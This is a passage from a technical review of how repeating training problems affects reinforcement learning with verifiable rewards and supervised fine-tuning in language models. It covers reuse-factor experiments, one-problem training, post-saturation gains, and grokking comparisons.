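If repeated prompts cause overfitting, more repetition should make it worse. Tan and colleagues tested this by varying the reuse factor τ, the number of times a run trains on each prompt, while keeping the total number of prompt visits the same. A run with τ = 25 uses one twenty-fifth as many prompts as a run with τ = 1, and both make the same number of updates.

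The experiment used two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the base version and one trained to follow instructions. Tan and colleagues measured test loss, the share of the 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong after training. Test loss hardly changed up to τ = 25 and rose moderately beyond that. At τ = 100, they saw clear signs of overfitting. They show the size of the harm only in a graph and do not state how many problems each subset contained.

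### Why the total has to stay fixed

More updates usually improve a model, even on old problems. The same study fitted a curve to the base model's test loss L after one pass over D problems:

L = e^0.0359 × D^−0.0409

By this formula, the model gets about 76% of the held-out problems wrong after 2,000 training problems and 67% wrong after 50,000. If one run made a single pass over 2,000 problems and another made 25 passes over the same 2,000, the second would get 25 times as many updates, and the benefit of those updates could hide several points of harm from repetition. Fixing the total number of problems processed, counting repeats, gives every run the same number of updates.

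The full training collection had about 50,000 problems. If training also totaled 50,000 visits, τ = 25 means 2,000 distinct problems and τ = 100 means 500. On that assumption, 25 passes over 2,000 problems did about as well as one pass over 50,000.

But because the total is fixed, the set at τ = 100 has only a quarter as many problems as the set at τ = 25, so the harm could come from the extra visits, the smaller set or both. Tan and colleagues also sorted each set from easy to hard and repeated that order in every epoch, so a run with τ = 1 goes from easy to hard once, while a run with τ = 25 returns to easy problems 24 times. Those returns might protect skills that the model would otherwise lose, and so offset some of the harm from repetition.

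The comparison also uses only each run's final score, so it does not show whether held-out accuracy fell during any run. The τ = 100 run could have ended with a worse score simply because it stopped improving early.

The test could have missed a loss of one or two points at τ = 25. The base model finished its main training run with 33.8% of the held-out problems right, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single set of answers. Tan and colleagues ran each configuration three times, which reduces the noise, but not enough to rule out a loss that small.

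So clear harm begins somewhere between 25 and 100 visits for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a small KL penalty. In the same study, larger models learned more from each problem. They might also fit individual problems sooner, but the reuse experiment tested only the 7-billion-parameter model.

### The same 32 prompts at every step

In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on batches in which up to three quarters of the problems were ones the model had recently solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. A problem had to wait ten steps before it could return, and could return at most 15 times. Accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training but then levelled off. In two of the three comparisons, the ordinary run went on for longer and levelled off about two points higher.

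Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused prompts too aggressively and that the model overfitted to a small number of them. Fifteen reuses is well below the 25 visits that did no clear harm in the τ experiment, but replay also changes which problems the model sees, because it favors those of medium difficulty. The Llama run also had technical trouble, and some steps took 20 minutes instead of one or two. The curves show accuracy only levelling off, which is not enough to call this overfitting.

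To choose the waiting period, they tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. All four worked equally well, which surprised them because a two-step wait brings the same prompts back very quickly. They then trained on the same 32 prompts at every step. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was at least as high as with training on the full set of 13,000 problems.

With 32 prompts in the set and 32 in each batch, every step is a full epoch. Such a run reaches τ = 100 at step 100, and the ordinary run in that series lasted 800 steps. Taken at face value, the result would mean a model can tolerate far more repetition than Tan and colleagues found.

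Qwen2.5 models can improve even when the rewards are random, so Baroian and Berger do not take the higher benchmark score as evidence that the model learned to reason from those 32 problems. They treat all their tests on this model as invalid and rely on the other two models for their main results. They also suspect that published runs on a single problem benefit from the same effect.

Their caution seems right. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen three of the six benchmarks (MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024) in pretraining, so recall could account for part of the gain. Learning the answer format could also account for part of it, and that doesn't require 13,000 problems. Training Llama on the same 32 prompts, or training Qwen on them with random rewards, would show how much of the gain depends on the problems.

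### Training on 60 to 500 examples

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 100, 200 and 500 examples of three kinds of generated problem. Counting problems ask, for example, how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are both even and divisible by 3. Graph problems ask for things like the longest path through a network, and spatial problems ask where two objects end up after a series of moves. They rated each problem's difficulty by how many of ten other models solved it. The easy sets contained only problems that at least two thirds of these models solved, and the mixed sets had roughly equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems.

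The table gives accuracy in percent on test problems of all three difficulties, before training and after training on each number of examples.

| Training set | Before training | 100 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
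| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Among the easy sets, only the one with 100 counting problems led to a clear breakdown. Validation reward peaked at 0.89 at step 150 and fell to 0.59 by step 300, and the model ended worse than before training. Bauer and colleagues infer that stable training on easy problems needs somewhere between 100 and 200 examples.

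This looks more like a run that broke down than a threshold for overfitting. The model produced fewer correct responses after step 150, and its gradient spiked to more than 850 times the usual size. The reward may have contributed, because it included small bonuses for format and small penalties for long solutions. Eight correct answers to an easy problem could therefore still earn slightly different rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would have magnified those differences, as it may have done in the process-control run.

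The paper does not state the number of passes, so it has to be estimated from the batch size, which was eight for counting and four for the spatial experiment. These sizes probably count prompts, not rollouts, since each prompt had five rollouts and a batch of four could not hold them all. If so, the 300-step counting runs made about 24 passes over 100 examples and about five over 500, while the 1,000-step spatial runs made about 40 over 100 examples. Accuracy roughly doubled in the spatial runs, so a model can be much more accurate after 40 passes over a very small set than it was before training.

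The benefit of mixed difficulty also depends on the task. At 100 examples, the mixed set did better on counting and spatial problems but worse on graphs. Hard graph problems need long responses, and many hit the length limit before the model gave an answer. Bauer and colleagues say that mixing made the data up to five times as efficient, because 100 mixed counting problems gave the same accuracy as 500 easy ones. But 200 easy problems came within 4.2 points of that accuracy, which is inside the margin of error for a 200-question test. The test problems were also of mixed difficulty, so the mixed training sets resembled the test more closely.

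Larger training sets did not reliably improve accuracy. Counting accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the set grew from 100 to 500 mixed examples, though validation reward was still rising when the run stopped. Because the number of steps was fixed, the model saw each problem in the larger set about a fifth as often. Each configuration was run only once, so the drop may be partly due to chance, but these results provide no evidence that new problems help more than repeated ones over a short run.

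He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller set in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about long conversations from stored notes. One run used only 60 examples for three epochs, or about 45 steps. Its score for word overlap with the correct answers rose only slightly, from 0.141 to 0.151, on 415 test questions of the same kind. Three passes are too few to test for overfitting on a set of any size.

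### Repetition in supervised fine-tuning

The strongest results in favor of repetition come from supervised fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained on reasoning traces, solutions of up to 10,000 tokens generated by a stronger model. Like Tan and colleagues, they fixed the total amount of training, so every run in the table made 51,200 updates with one example each. The scores are average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

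| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo3-7B for 128 epochs on 400 examples gave more than twice the accuracy of training it for one epoch on 51,200 examples. By 32 epochs, the model's top guess for the next token was right essentially every time on its training examples, so it had memorized them. Its loss on held-out traces rose, which would normally count as overfitting, but it solved more benchmark problems.

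Much of this improvement came from learning to finish responses. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response cannot give a final answer. If these rates apply to the accuracies in the table, about 70% of the finished responses were correct after one epoch and about 44% after 32. The responses finished after one epoch probably came from easier problems, so the fall does not mean that the model reasoned worse. It does suggest that repetition taught the model to finish solutions more than it taught new mathematics. Consistent with this, traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as traces with right ones in a separate experiment.

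The other two models tolerated less repetition. Qwen3-8B did best at 16 epochs, and Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its best score between 8 and 128 epochs. So even at the same number of updates, the best number of epochs varied at least twofold between models.

These numbers can't safely be applied to RLVR. RLVR has no fixed text to memorize, so it has no counterpart to Kopiczko and colleagues' rule of stopping when the model predicts its training tokens almost perfectly. It also often starts from a model that has already learned to finish its answers through supervised training. But when it starts from a base model, part of the early gain may likewise come from finishing on time and putting the answer where the checker reads it. Those habits apply to every problem, so the model could learn them as well from a small set repeated many times as from a large one. That would help explain why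 Tan and colleagues found so little harm up to τ = 25.

### Should larger sets tolerate more passes?

A single limit on epochs makes sense only if it holds for problem sets of any size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit depends on dataset size in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The paper defines the effective reuse rate E(K, N) as the number of fresh points a single pass would need to match the test error of K epochs on N points, divided by N. If five epochs on 1,000 points give the same test error as one pass over 4,000 fresh points, the effective reuse rate is 4.

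When K is much smaller than log N, E is close to K, and repeating a data point helps almost as much as adding a new one. When K is much larger, E levels off at a multiple of log N, and further epochs add almost nothing. Going from a thousand points to a million only doubles this ceiling. The log N result assumes a constant learning rate, and if the inputs follow a distribution with many rare features, the ceiling instead grows as a power of N.

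The same theory can be applied to the τ experiment. The error above the unavoidable minimum is roughly proportional to

log(KN) / (KN) for few epochs, and 1 / N for many

Tan and colleagues kept KN constant, where K is their τ. The first expression therefore stays the same as τ rises, so the test loss is flat. The second grows in proportion to τ because N shrinks. Once repetition stops helping, going from τ = 25 to τ = 100 would quadruple this part of the error. The predicted curve is flat and then rises, much like the one they observed. But in this theory, a run whose learning rate suits its length stops improving without getting worse. We would therefore expect a poor final score at τ = 100 from an early plateau as well as from overfitting in the strict sense.

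Yan and colleagues also pretrained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens. Again, the number of epochs after which repetition stopped helping grew in line with log N. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had assumed that this number was the same for datasets of every size.

The log N rule for linear regression has no clear basis in RLVR, because repeated passes in regression fit the noise in fixed labels, whereas RLVR's reference answers are mostly right and much of its noise comes from sampling, which changes each time the model revisits a problem. The more general idea may still hold, since ten problems cannot exercise as many skills as ten thousand, however often the model trains on them.

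Existing RLVR runs do not reveal a simple relationship between the size of a set and the number of passes it tolerates:

| Training set | Distinct problems | Passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy counting problems, Qwen3-4B | 100 | about 24 | Broke down after about 12 |
| Easy spatial problems, Qwen3-4B | 100 | about 40 | Accuracy nearly doubled |
| A 2.5% sample of the *DAPO* problems, Qwen3-4B-Base | about 325 | 59 | Still improving |
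| Dafny programs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 618 | 13 | Small fall, within the margin of error |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 7,500 | 20 | Plateau after 5 |

The run on the largest set plateaued first, while a run on one of the smaller sets was still improving after 59 passes. The runs differ in much more than dataset size, including how many of the problems the model could already solve before training. A direct test would vary dataset size and the number of passes separately, for example by training on 500 and on 5,000 problems and scoring each run after 25 and after 100 passes. The extra updates would help every run to some extent, but the comparison would show whether the model keeps improving for longer on the larger set.

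### Epoch counts in published recipes

Most published recipes stay well below 25 passes. For supervised fine-tuning, Kopiczko and colleagues list two epochs for *Olmo 3*, two to three for DeepSeek-R1, five for s1 and 15 for LIMO, which used a small curated set. *Olmo 3* gives the length of its reinforcement learning in steps, and with roughly 100,000 prompts, even the extended run of 2,300 steps would have needed more than 1,000 prompts per step to reach 25 passes. The ordinary 800-step run by Baroian and Berger went through its 13,000 problems about twice. Runs on smaller open datasets can reach 25 passes sooner. At *DAPO*'s rate of 512 prompts per step, a run on its 17,000 problems would take about 830 steps, or fewer if it discards many groups. A run of 2,300 steps would make about 69 passes, within the range where Tan and colleagues began to see harm, though *DAPO*'s dataset is probably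 much larger than theirs.

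## Test accuracy that rises after training accuracy saturates

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem for 2,000 steps. Training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps, and test accuracy kept rising long afterwards. The reuse experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that harm begins somewhere between 25 and 100 visits per problem. By that estimate, the model should have overfit almost at once, because it saw the same problem at every step.

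### One problem in place of 1,209

The problem came from a pool of 1,209 problems that Wang and colleagues picked at random from DeepScaleR, an open collection of mathematics problems. They first trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much accuracy on each one varied between epochs. Because of that initial training, one-problem training takes at least as much computing power as ordinary training, and they don't present it as a way to save any.

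Their training software discards incomplete batches, so they copied the chosen problem 128 times to fill a batch. At each step, the model wrote eight rollouts for every copy, 1,024 in all, and the software used them to update the model eight times. Over 2,000 steps, the problem appeared in training 256,000 times.

They tested a checkpoint every 20 steps on six benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench) and reported the checkpoint with the best average. The table gives accuracy in percent.

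| Training set | Visits per problem in 2,000 steps | Best checkpoint | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind-pressure problem | 256,000 | 1540 | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Circle problem | 256,000 | 2000 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 128,000 | 1980 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| Pool of 1,209 | 212 | 1560 | 73.6 | 35.9 |
| MATH training set, 7,500 | 34 | 2000 | 74.4 | 36.7 |

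The trained models' averages lie within 1.7 points of each other. If the questions count as a random sample, the standard error of each average is between about 1.4 and 2 points, so the differences are too small to rank the training sets. All five runs may have reached the limit of what this model could already do. The developer's instruction-trained version of the same model averages 35.6% without any of this training. If the runs did reach that limit, the result is better evidence that the other 1,208 problems added little than that one problem can teach a lot.

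Much of the rise also comes from better formatting. The untrained model put its answer in the required box in only about 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and roughly 40% of its responses repeated themselves endlessly. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any final answer that the checker could read, right or wrong, MATH-500 accuracy reached 65.0% and the average reached 28.7%. Training on the circle problem therefore added 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 points on the average beyond the gain from formatting. Even without training, putting the wind-pressure problem and a solution in the prompt raised MATH-500 accuracy to 59.0%.

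Contamination could explain some of the remainder, since Qwen2.5 models had probably seen MATH-500 in pretraining. In a conference talk, Yiping Wang accepted that contamination happens but argued that it does not overturn the result. The MinervaMath scores support his argument. The completion test showed almost no contamination on MinervaMath in the 7-billion-parameter version, yet the wind-pressure run scored 29.8% on that benchmark, compared with 17.6% with the format reward and 8.1% before training.

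### The wind-pressure problem

The pressure P on a sail is proportional to its area A times the cube of the wind speed V. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the question asks which speed puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The solution takes three steps:

P = kAV³

4 = k × 2 × 8³, so k = 1/256

32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³, so V³ = 2048 and V ≈ 12.70

The dataset's reference answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The untrained model usually works correctly up to the cube root, then gives varying values for it. In 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% in 12.8. At a 6.3% success rate, about 40% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure, so the first batches already provided plenty of training signal.

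To earn the reward, the model had to replace the correct value with an incorrect one. By step 500, it correctly derived V³ = 2048 but then gave the cube root as 12.8. Nothing in the working supports 12.8, so that last step is answer memorization. A model can therefore memorize the answer to its training problem while it improves on other problems.

Training on the cube root alone helps much less. When Wang and colleagues cut the prompt down to calculating the cube root of 2048, the model did only slightly better than when trained with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem works better because its solution has several steps, which gives the model more ways to vary its reasoning.

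### How large the late gain is

Wang and colleagues call the improvement after saturation "post-saturation generalization". With the wind-pressure problem, the six-benchmark average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1540. With the circle problem, which asks for the slope parameter of a line that cuts a given circle in a chord of length 4, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2000.

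Their record of the wind-pressure run on MATH-500 shows when the improvement came (all figures in percent except the step).

| Step | Responses with a boxed answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 |
| 1300 | 96.6 | 72.2 |
| 1860 | 94.2 | 74.0 |

Of the 38 points gained, 33.8 came in the first 60 steps. The other 4.2 took 1,800 steps, and more frequent boxing can't explain them because the share of boxed answers fell slightly. When a larger model, QwQ-32B, checked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, boxed or not, measured accuracy rose by 4.0 points over the same period.

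The wind-pressure run's late gain is close to the limit of what these tests can detect. The 4.2-point gain on MATH-500 is about as large as the 95% margin of error, and the 3.4-point gain on the six-benchmark average is about two standard errors. Each gain is measured up to the checkpoint that scored highest on that measure, so luck probably inflates both a little.

The circle run's 9.9-point gain is well beyond chance, but it starts from a low base. At step 500 the run averaged about 25.8%, less than the format reward alone achieved and less than the wind-pressure run had reached by step 100. Some of the later rise may be late format learning or recovery from a dip, but these can't explain all of it, because the run finished 7 points above the format baseline.

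Late gains also depend on the problem. Wang and colleagues trained on each of 14 problems separately. The five highest MATH-500 scores, from 71.4% to 74.4%, all came at step 940 or later. With one number theory problem, accuracy peaked at 64.0% at step 20, no better than with the format reward, and with another it peaked at 65.6% at step 80. The ranking by variance predicted these scores poorly, as the problem ranked last reached 72.2%. The topic also mattered little, and training on the circle problem helped in algebra and number theory as well as geometry. Such transfer may not extend far outside mathematics. On logic puzzles, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one problem helped with puzzles of the same type but hardly with others.

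### Where the signal comes from at 99%

Learning can continue after training accuracy saturates because some rollouts still fail. A group in which all eight rollouts succeed produces no update, but at a success rate of 99%, about 8% of groups contain a failure. With 128 copies of the problem in every batch, about ten groups per step do. Even at 99.9%, the one-problem batch averages one such group per step. An ordinary run visits each problem only once per epoch, so a problem with such a high success rate would rarely give a signal. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the gradient from rewards stayed above zero after step 100.

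Failures persist partly because the training objective includes an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for spreading probability over more tokens. The bonus keeps the model sampling less likely continuations, some of which go wrong. Without it, accuracy improved little after about step 150, and the best six-benchmark average was 32.6% instead of 35.0%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which also makes rollouts more varied, added another 0.8 points. Most of the post-saturation gain in this run therefore seems to depend on deliberately making rollouts more varied.

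Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus makes the model try new ways of reasoning, while the reward discourages those that no longer solve the familiar problem. They leave the analysis to future work. However, in one of their comparisons on the same problem, the bonus still raised the average from 27.6% to 29.2% when the reward checked only the format. Part of the bonus's benefit may therefore not depend on checking whether the reasoning works, though a difference of 1.6 points between single runs is small.

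Work on larger sets of solved problems also suggests that varied responses help. When Liang and colleagues sampled more varied rollouts on MATH problems that were too easy for the model, pass@1 on the 4-billion-parameter model improved by 4.4 points but pass@16 by only 0.7, so the model mostly became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead adds constructed wrong responses to prompts that the model always solves. Over 80 steps, 443 newly solved prompts joined the pool, and AIME 2025 accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.7%. That test has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

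Saturated training accuracy alone is a poor reason to stop a run. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) advises also checking test accuracy, and considers further training futile once both curves are flat.

### Gibberish on the training problem

After about 1,400 steps of training on the wind-pressure problem, or 1.4 million rollouts, the model's responses to it became incoherent. A response from step 1,860 mixes pieces of the correct derivation with fragments of several languages and computer code, then ends with 12.8 in a box. The circle run reached the same state after about 1,800 steps.

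Responses to test problems stayed readable. One MATH-500 problem asks for the roots of (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, which are 3, 5 and 7. The untrained model repeated the question and never answered. At step 500 the model found only 5, at step 1300 it found all three, and at step 1860 it found them again by a different method. Words such as "recheck" also became more frequent in test responses late in the run.

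The gibberish is not overfitting under the strict definition, because test accuracy did not fall, although Wang and colleagues call it that. It is an unusually visible case of problem-specific learning, since the change in style appeared on one prompt and hardly spread to others. The checker grades only the final answer, so nonsense does not lower the reward as long as the boxed answer is correct, and the entropy bonus rewards unpredictable tokens. The bonus is therefore a likely cause, and the timing fits, because entropy and response length both surged shortly before the gibberish appeared. Checking whether a run without the bonus also degenerates would settle whether the bonus is responsible.

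The difference in sampling temperature may somewhat exaggerate the contrast between training and test responses. The model wrote its training responses at temperature 0.6 but answered MATH-500 at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely token. Temperature 0 would hide strange tokens that had become more probable without becoming the top choice.

### Removing parts of the objective

Wang and colleagues then trained on the wind-pressure problem with different parts of the objective switched on. The policy gradient is the part that uses the advantages. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each update. The scores are each run's best on each benchmark, in percent.

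| Parts of the objective | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Policy gradient | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL penalty | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| All of these and the entropy bonus | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| The same with the bonus tripled | 73.6 | 15.4 |
| Policy gradient, entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| Weight decay, KL penalty | 39.0 | 10.0 |
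| Weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | 65.4 | 7.1 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 | 8.8 |

The policy gradient alone gives most of the improvement, and the entropy bonus adds about four points on MATH-500. Weight decay and the KL penalty make no clear difference. Differences of a point or less are not meaningful here, because the same full objective got a different score, 74.0%, in another comparison.

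In the last row, the entropy bonus alone, with no reward, brought the model close to the format baseline in 20 steps. The model's output then became random and its accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gain also comes from format. A little extra randomness could break the repetition that ruined many of the untrained model's responses.

### The comparison with grokking

Test accuracy that improves after the model has mastered its training data resembles grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described in *Grokking*. They trained networks on small, artificially generated datasets such as arithmetic tables. The networks first fit their training examples while doing no better than chance on unseen ones, then reached perfect accuracy on the unseen examples after much more training.

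Wang and colleagues argue that their effect differs from grokking because grokking depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay, and their run improved just as much without it. It is doubtful that grokking depends so heavily on regularization. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) calls the role of weight decay debated and cites cases of grokking without it, though the transition then tends to come later and less sharply. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites a two-layer network that groks modular arithmetic with no explicit regularization. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) concludes from its own model that delayed generalization can persist without weight decay.

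Other work gives weight decay a larger role. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains grokking as a shift from a "lazy" phase, in which a network fits its data while its internal features barely change, to a "rich" phase, in which it learns new features. Weight decay speeds up this shift. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) predicts that the delay before test accuracy rises is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and confirms this on an 84-by-90 grid of settings in modular addition. These results do not show that weight decay is essential to grokking in every network.

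The ablation was also a weak test, because weight decay had almost no effect to remove. Its coefficient was 0.01 and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, so with the usual optimizer weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − 10⁻⁸ at each update. Over the 16,000 updates in 2,000 steps, that would shrink the weights by about 0.016%. Removing it could hardly change the result, whatever mechanism produced the late gain. The experiment does establish that weight decay did not cause that gain.

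The shape of the curves is a better reason to distinguish the two phenomena. Grokking is puzzling because test accuracy stays poor for so long after the network has fitted its training data. In the wind-pressure run, accuracy on MATH-500 had nearly doubled by step 60 and then rose slowly, with no long delay or sudden jump. Wang and colleagues say they do not emphasize a sudden onset. A pretrained language model has also already learned a good deal of mathematics, whereas Power's networks had to find the rule from the training examples.

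*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses "grokking" in yet another sense, to mean a long phase in which the model earns almost no reward, followed by an abrupt rise in its success on the training problems. This delay comes before training accuracy saturates, so it isn't evidence about whether test accuracy rises afterward.

### Changing the label

The one-problem effect depends on which answer earns the reward, which suggests that it doesn't come only from format and repetition. Wang and colleagues changed the reference answer to the wind-pressure problem and compared peak accuracy on MATH-500. The original answer, 12.8, and the correct one, 12.7, gave similar peaks of 74.8% and 73.4%. Accuracy peaked at 57.0% with 4, a wrong answer that the untrained model sometimes gives, and at 64.4% with 929,725, which the model never guesses.

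In the last case, no rollout ever receives the reward, so every advantage is zero and only the other parts of the objective act on the model. The score therefore matches the 65.4% from the run without a policy gradient.

With the label 4, the model did learn to give the rewarded answer, but it scored 7.4 points lower than when it had no reward to learn from. Reinforcing 12.8 also reinforces a derivation that is sound until its last step. To reach 4, the model must go wrong earlier or abandon its own result, and either habit could hurt on other problems. The label test is therefore the study's best evidence that the content of the reward matters. Even so, the model trained on 4 scored 21 points above the untrained one, which again shows that much of the total improvement does not depend on correct reasoning.

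Wrong labels in a larger set lowered accuracy less when the model was unlikely to guess them. Wang and colleagues changed answers in the pool of 1,209 at random, for example by adding a number up to 10 or flipping the sign. With 60% of the labels wrong, the six-benchmark average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2%, lower than after training on the wind-pressure problem alone, even though about 120 labels were still correct.

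### The run on all 1,209 problems

The ordinary run in the same study behaved quite differently from the one-problem runs. At 128 problems per step, its 2,000 steps amount to

2,000 × 128 / 1,209 ≈ 212

visits per problem, or roughly 210 epochs. Training accuracy had still not saturated by then. Test accuracy showed no significant improvement after step 1000, about 106 visits in, and Wang and colleagues report that it started to drop before training accuracy converged.

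If the drop is real, it is overfitting in the strict sense, or close to it, in a paper better known for a model's resistance to overfitting. The number of visits per problem also fits the reuse experiment. But Wang and colleagues do not state the size of the drop. The best checkpoint came at step 1560, so test accuracy had set no new high for several hundred steps before it fell. The run on 7,500 MATH problems had its best checkpoint at the end, after only 34 visits per problem.

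Visiting each of 1,209 problems 212 times did more harm than visiting one problem 256,000 times. The reason may be the type of problem that still gives a signal late in training. The model understands the single problem and fails it only through occasional slips. In the larger pool, the easy problems stop giving a signal, and the updates come increasingly from hard or mislabelled ones. The pool contains at least one mislabelled problem, a paper-folding question with the answer 4/5 where 2/3 is right, and at least one hard problem, a probability question that the model almost never solves. Of the 14 problems used alone for training, these two gave the worst results on MATH-500, 54.0% and 45.0% respectively. A wrong label that the model can learn, such as 4, would do more harm than one it never guesses. Removing the faulty problems and repeating the run would test this conjecture.

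Not every model responds this well to training on a single problem. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the wind-pressure problem, its accuracy declined after about 100 steps, but it improved for longer when trained on sets of four or 16 problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy declined before step 200 in almost every setup. For both models, training stayed stable for more steps on the full pool than on a few problems, although test accuracy did not keep improving.

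All these test scores come from benchmarks that differ from the training pool in source and difficulty. The rest of the DeepScaleR collection could have supplied held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scoring the saved checkpoints on a few hundred of them would show whether the 1,209-problem run got worse at these problems and whether the one-problem runs got better.

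## Whether tiny training sets work on other models and tasks

The strongest results from one-problem training come from Qwen models specialized in mathematics. Wang and colleagues also trained other models on problems from the same pool of 1,209. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on their six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
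|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on one problem gives 87% of the improvement from training on the whole pool. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model, one problem gives 65% and 59%, and 16 problems give at least 90%. Llama hardly improves with any of the training sets, so its poor result with one problem is weak evidence about small sets in particular.

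### Eight problems in three subjects

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Salman Rahman, Jingyan Shen and colleagues varied the model, the subject and the number of training problems. They ran GRPO on sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems in mathematics and science. The third subject was graph problems, which were two kinds of generated puzzle, and its largest sets had 882 problems for Qwen and 256 for Llama. Each model trained on problems it had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the problems were about equally hard relative to each model's ability. This makes differences in learning speed easier to interpret.

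The selection procedure takes one problem for each success count, in order from 1 to 15, until the set is full. A set of eight thus contains only problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts, while the larger sets cover the whole range. The set of eight therefore differs from the larger sets in difficulty as well as size, which affects any comparison between them.

Every run lasted 496 steps, with one update per step on 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. The model therefore visits each problem 3,968 times when the training set has eight problems, but only 15 or 16 times when it has 2,048.

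Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first step at which training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run:

t_sat = first t ≤ T − 50 with r̄ₜ ≥ 0.99 r̄_max

Here r̄ₜ is the average training reward at step t and T is the last step. They then split the improvement in a test score M into two parts:

pre-saturation gain = M(t_sat) − M(0)

post-saturation residual = (highest M(t) from t_sat to T) − M(t_sat)

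The table gives the results, in percentage points, of training on eight problems. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 held-out science problems from the training source, and Quantum Lock is one of the two graph puzzles.

| Subject | Model | Saturation step | Test | Pre-saturation gain | Post-saturation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | MATH-500 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | MATH-500 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
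| Mathematics | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | MATH-500 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | SCP-Hard | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | SCP-Hard | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Science | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | SCP-Hard | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Graph | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | Quantum Lock | 8.3 | 4.9 |
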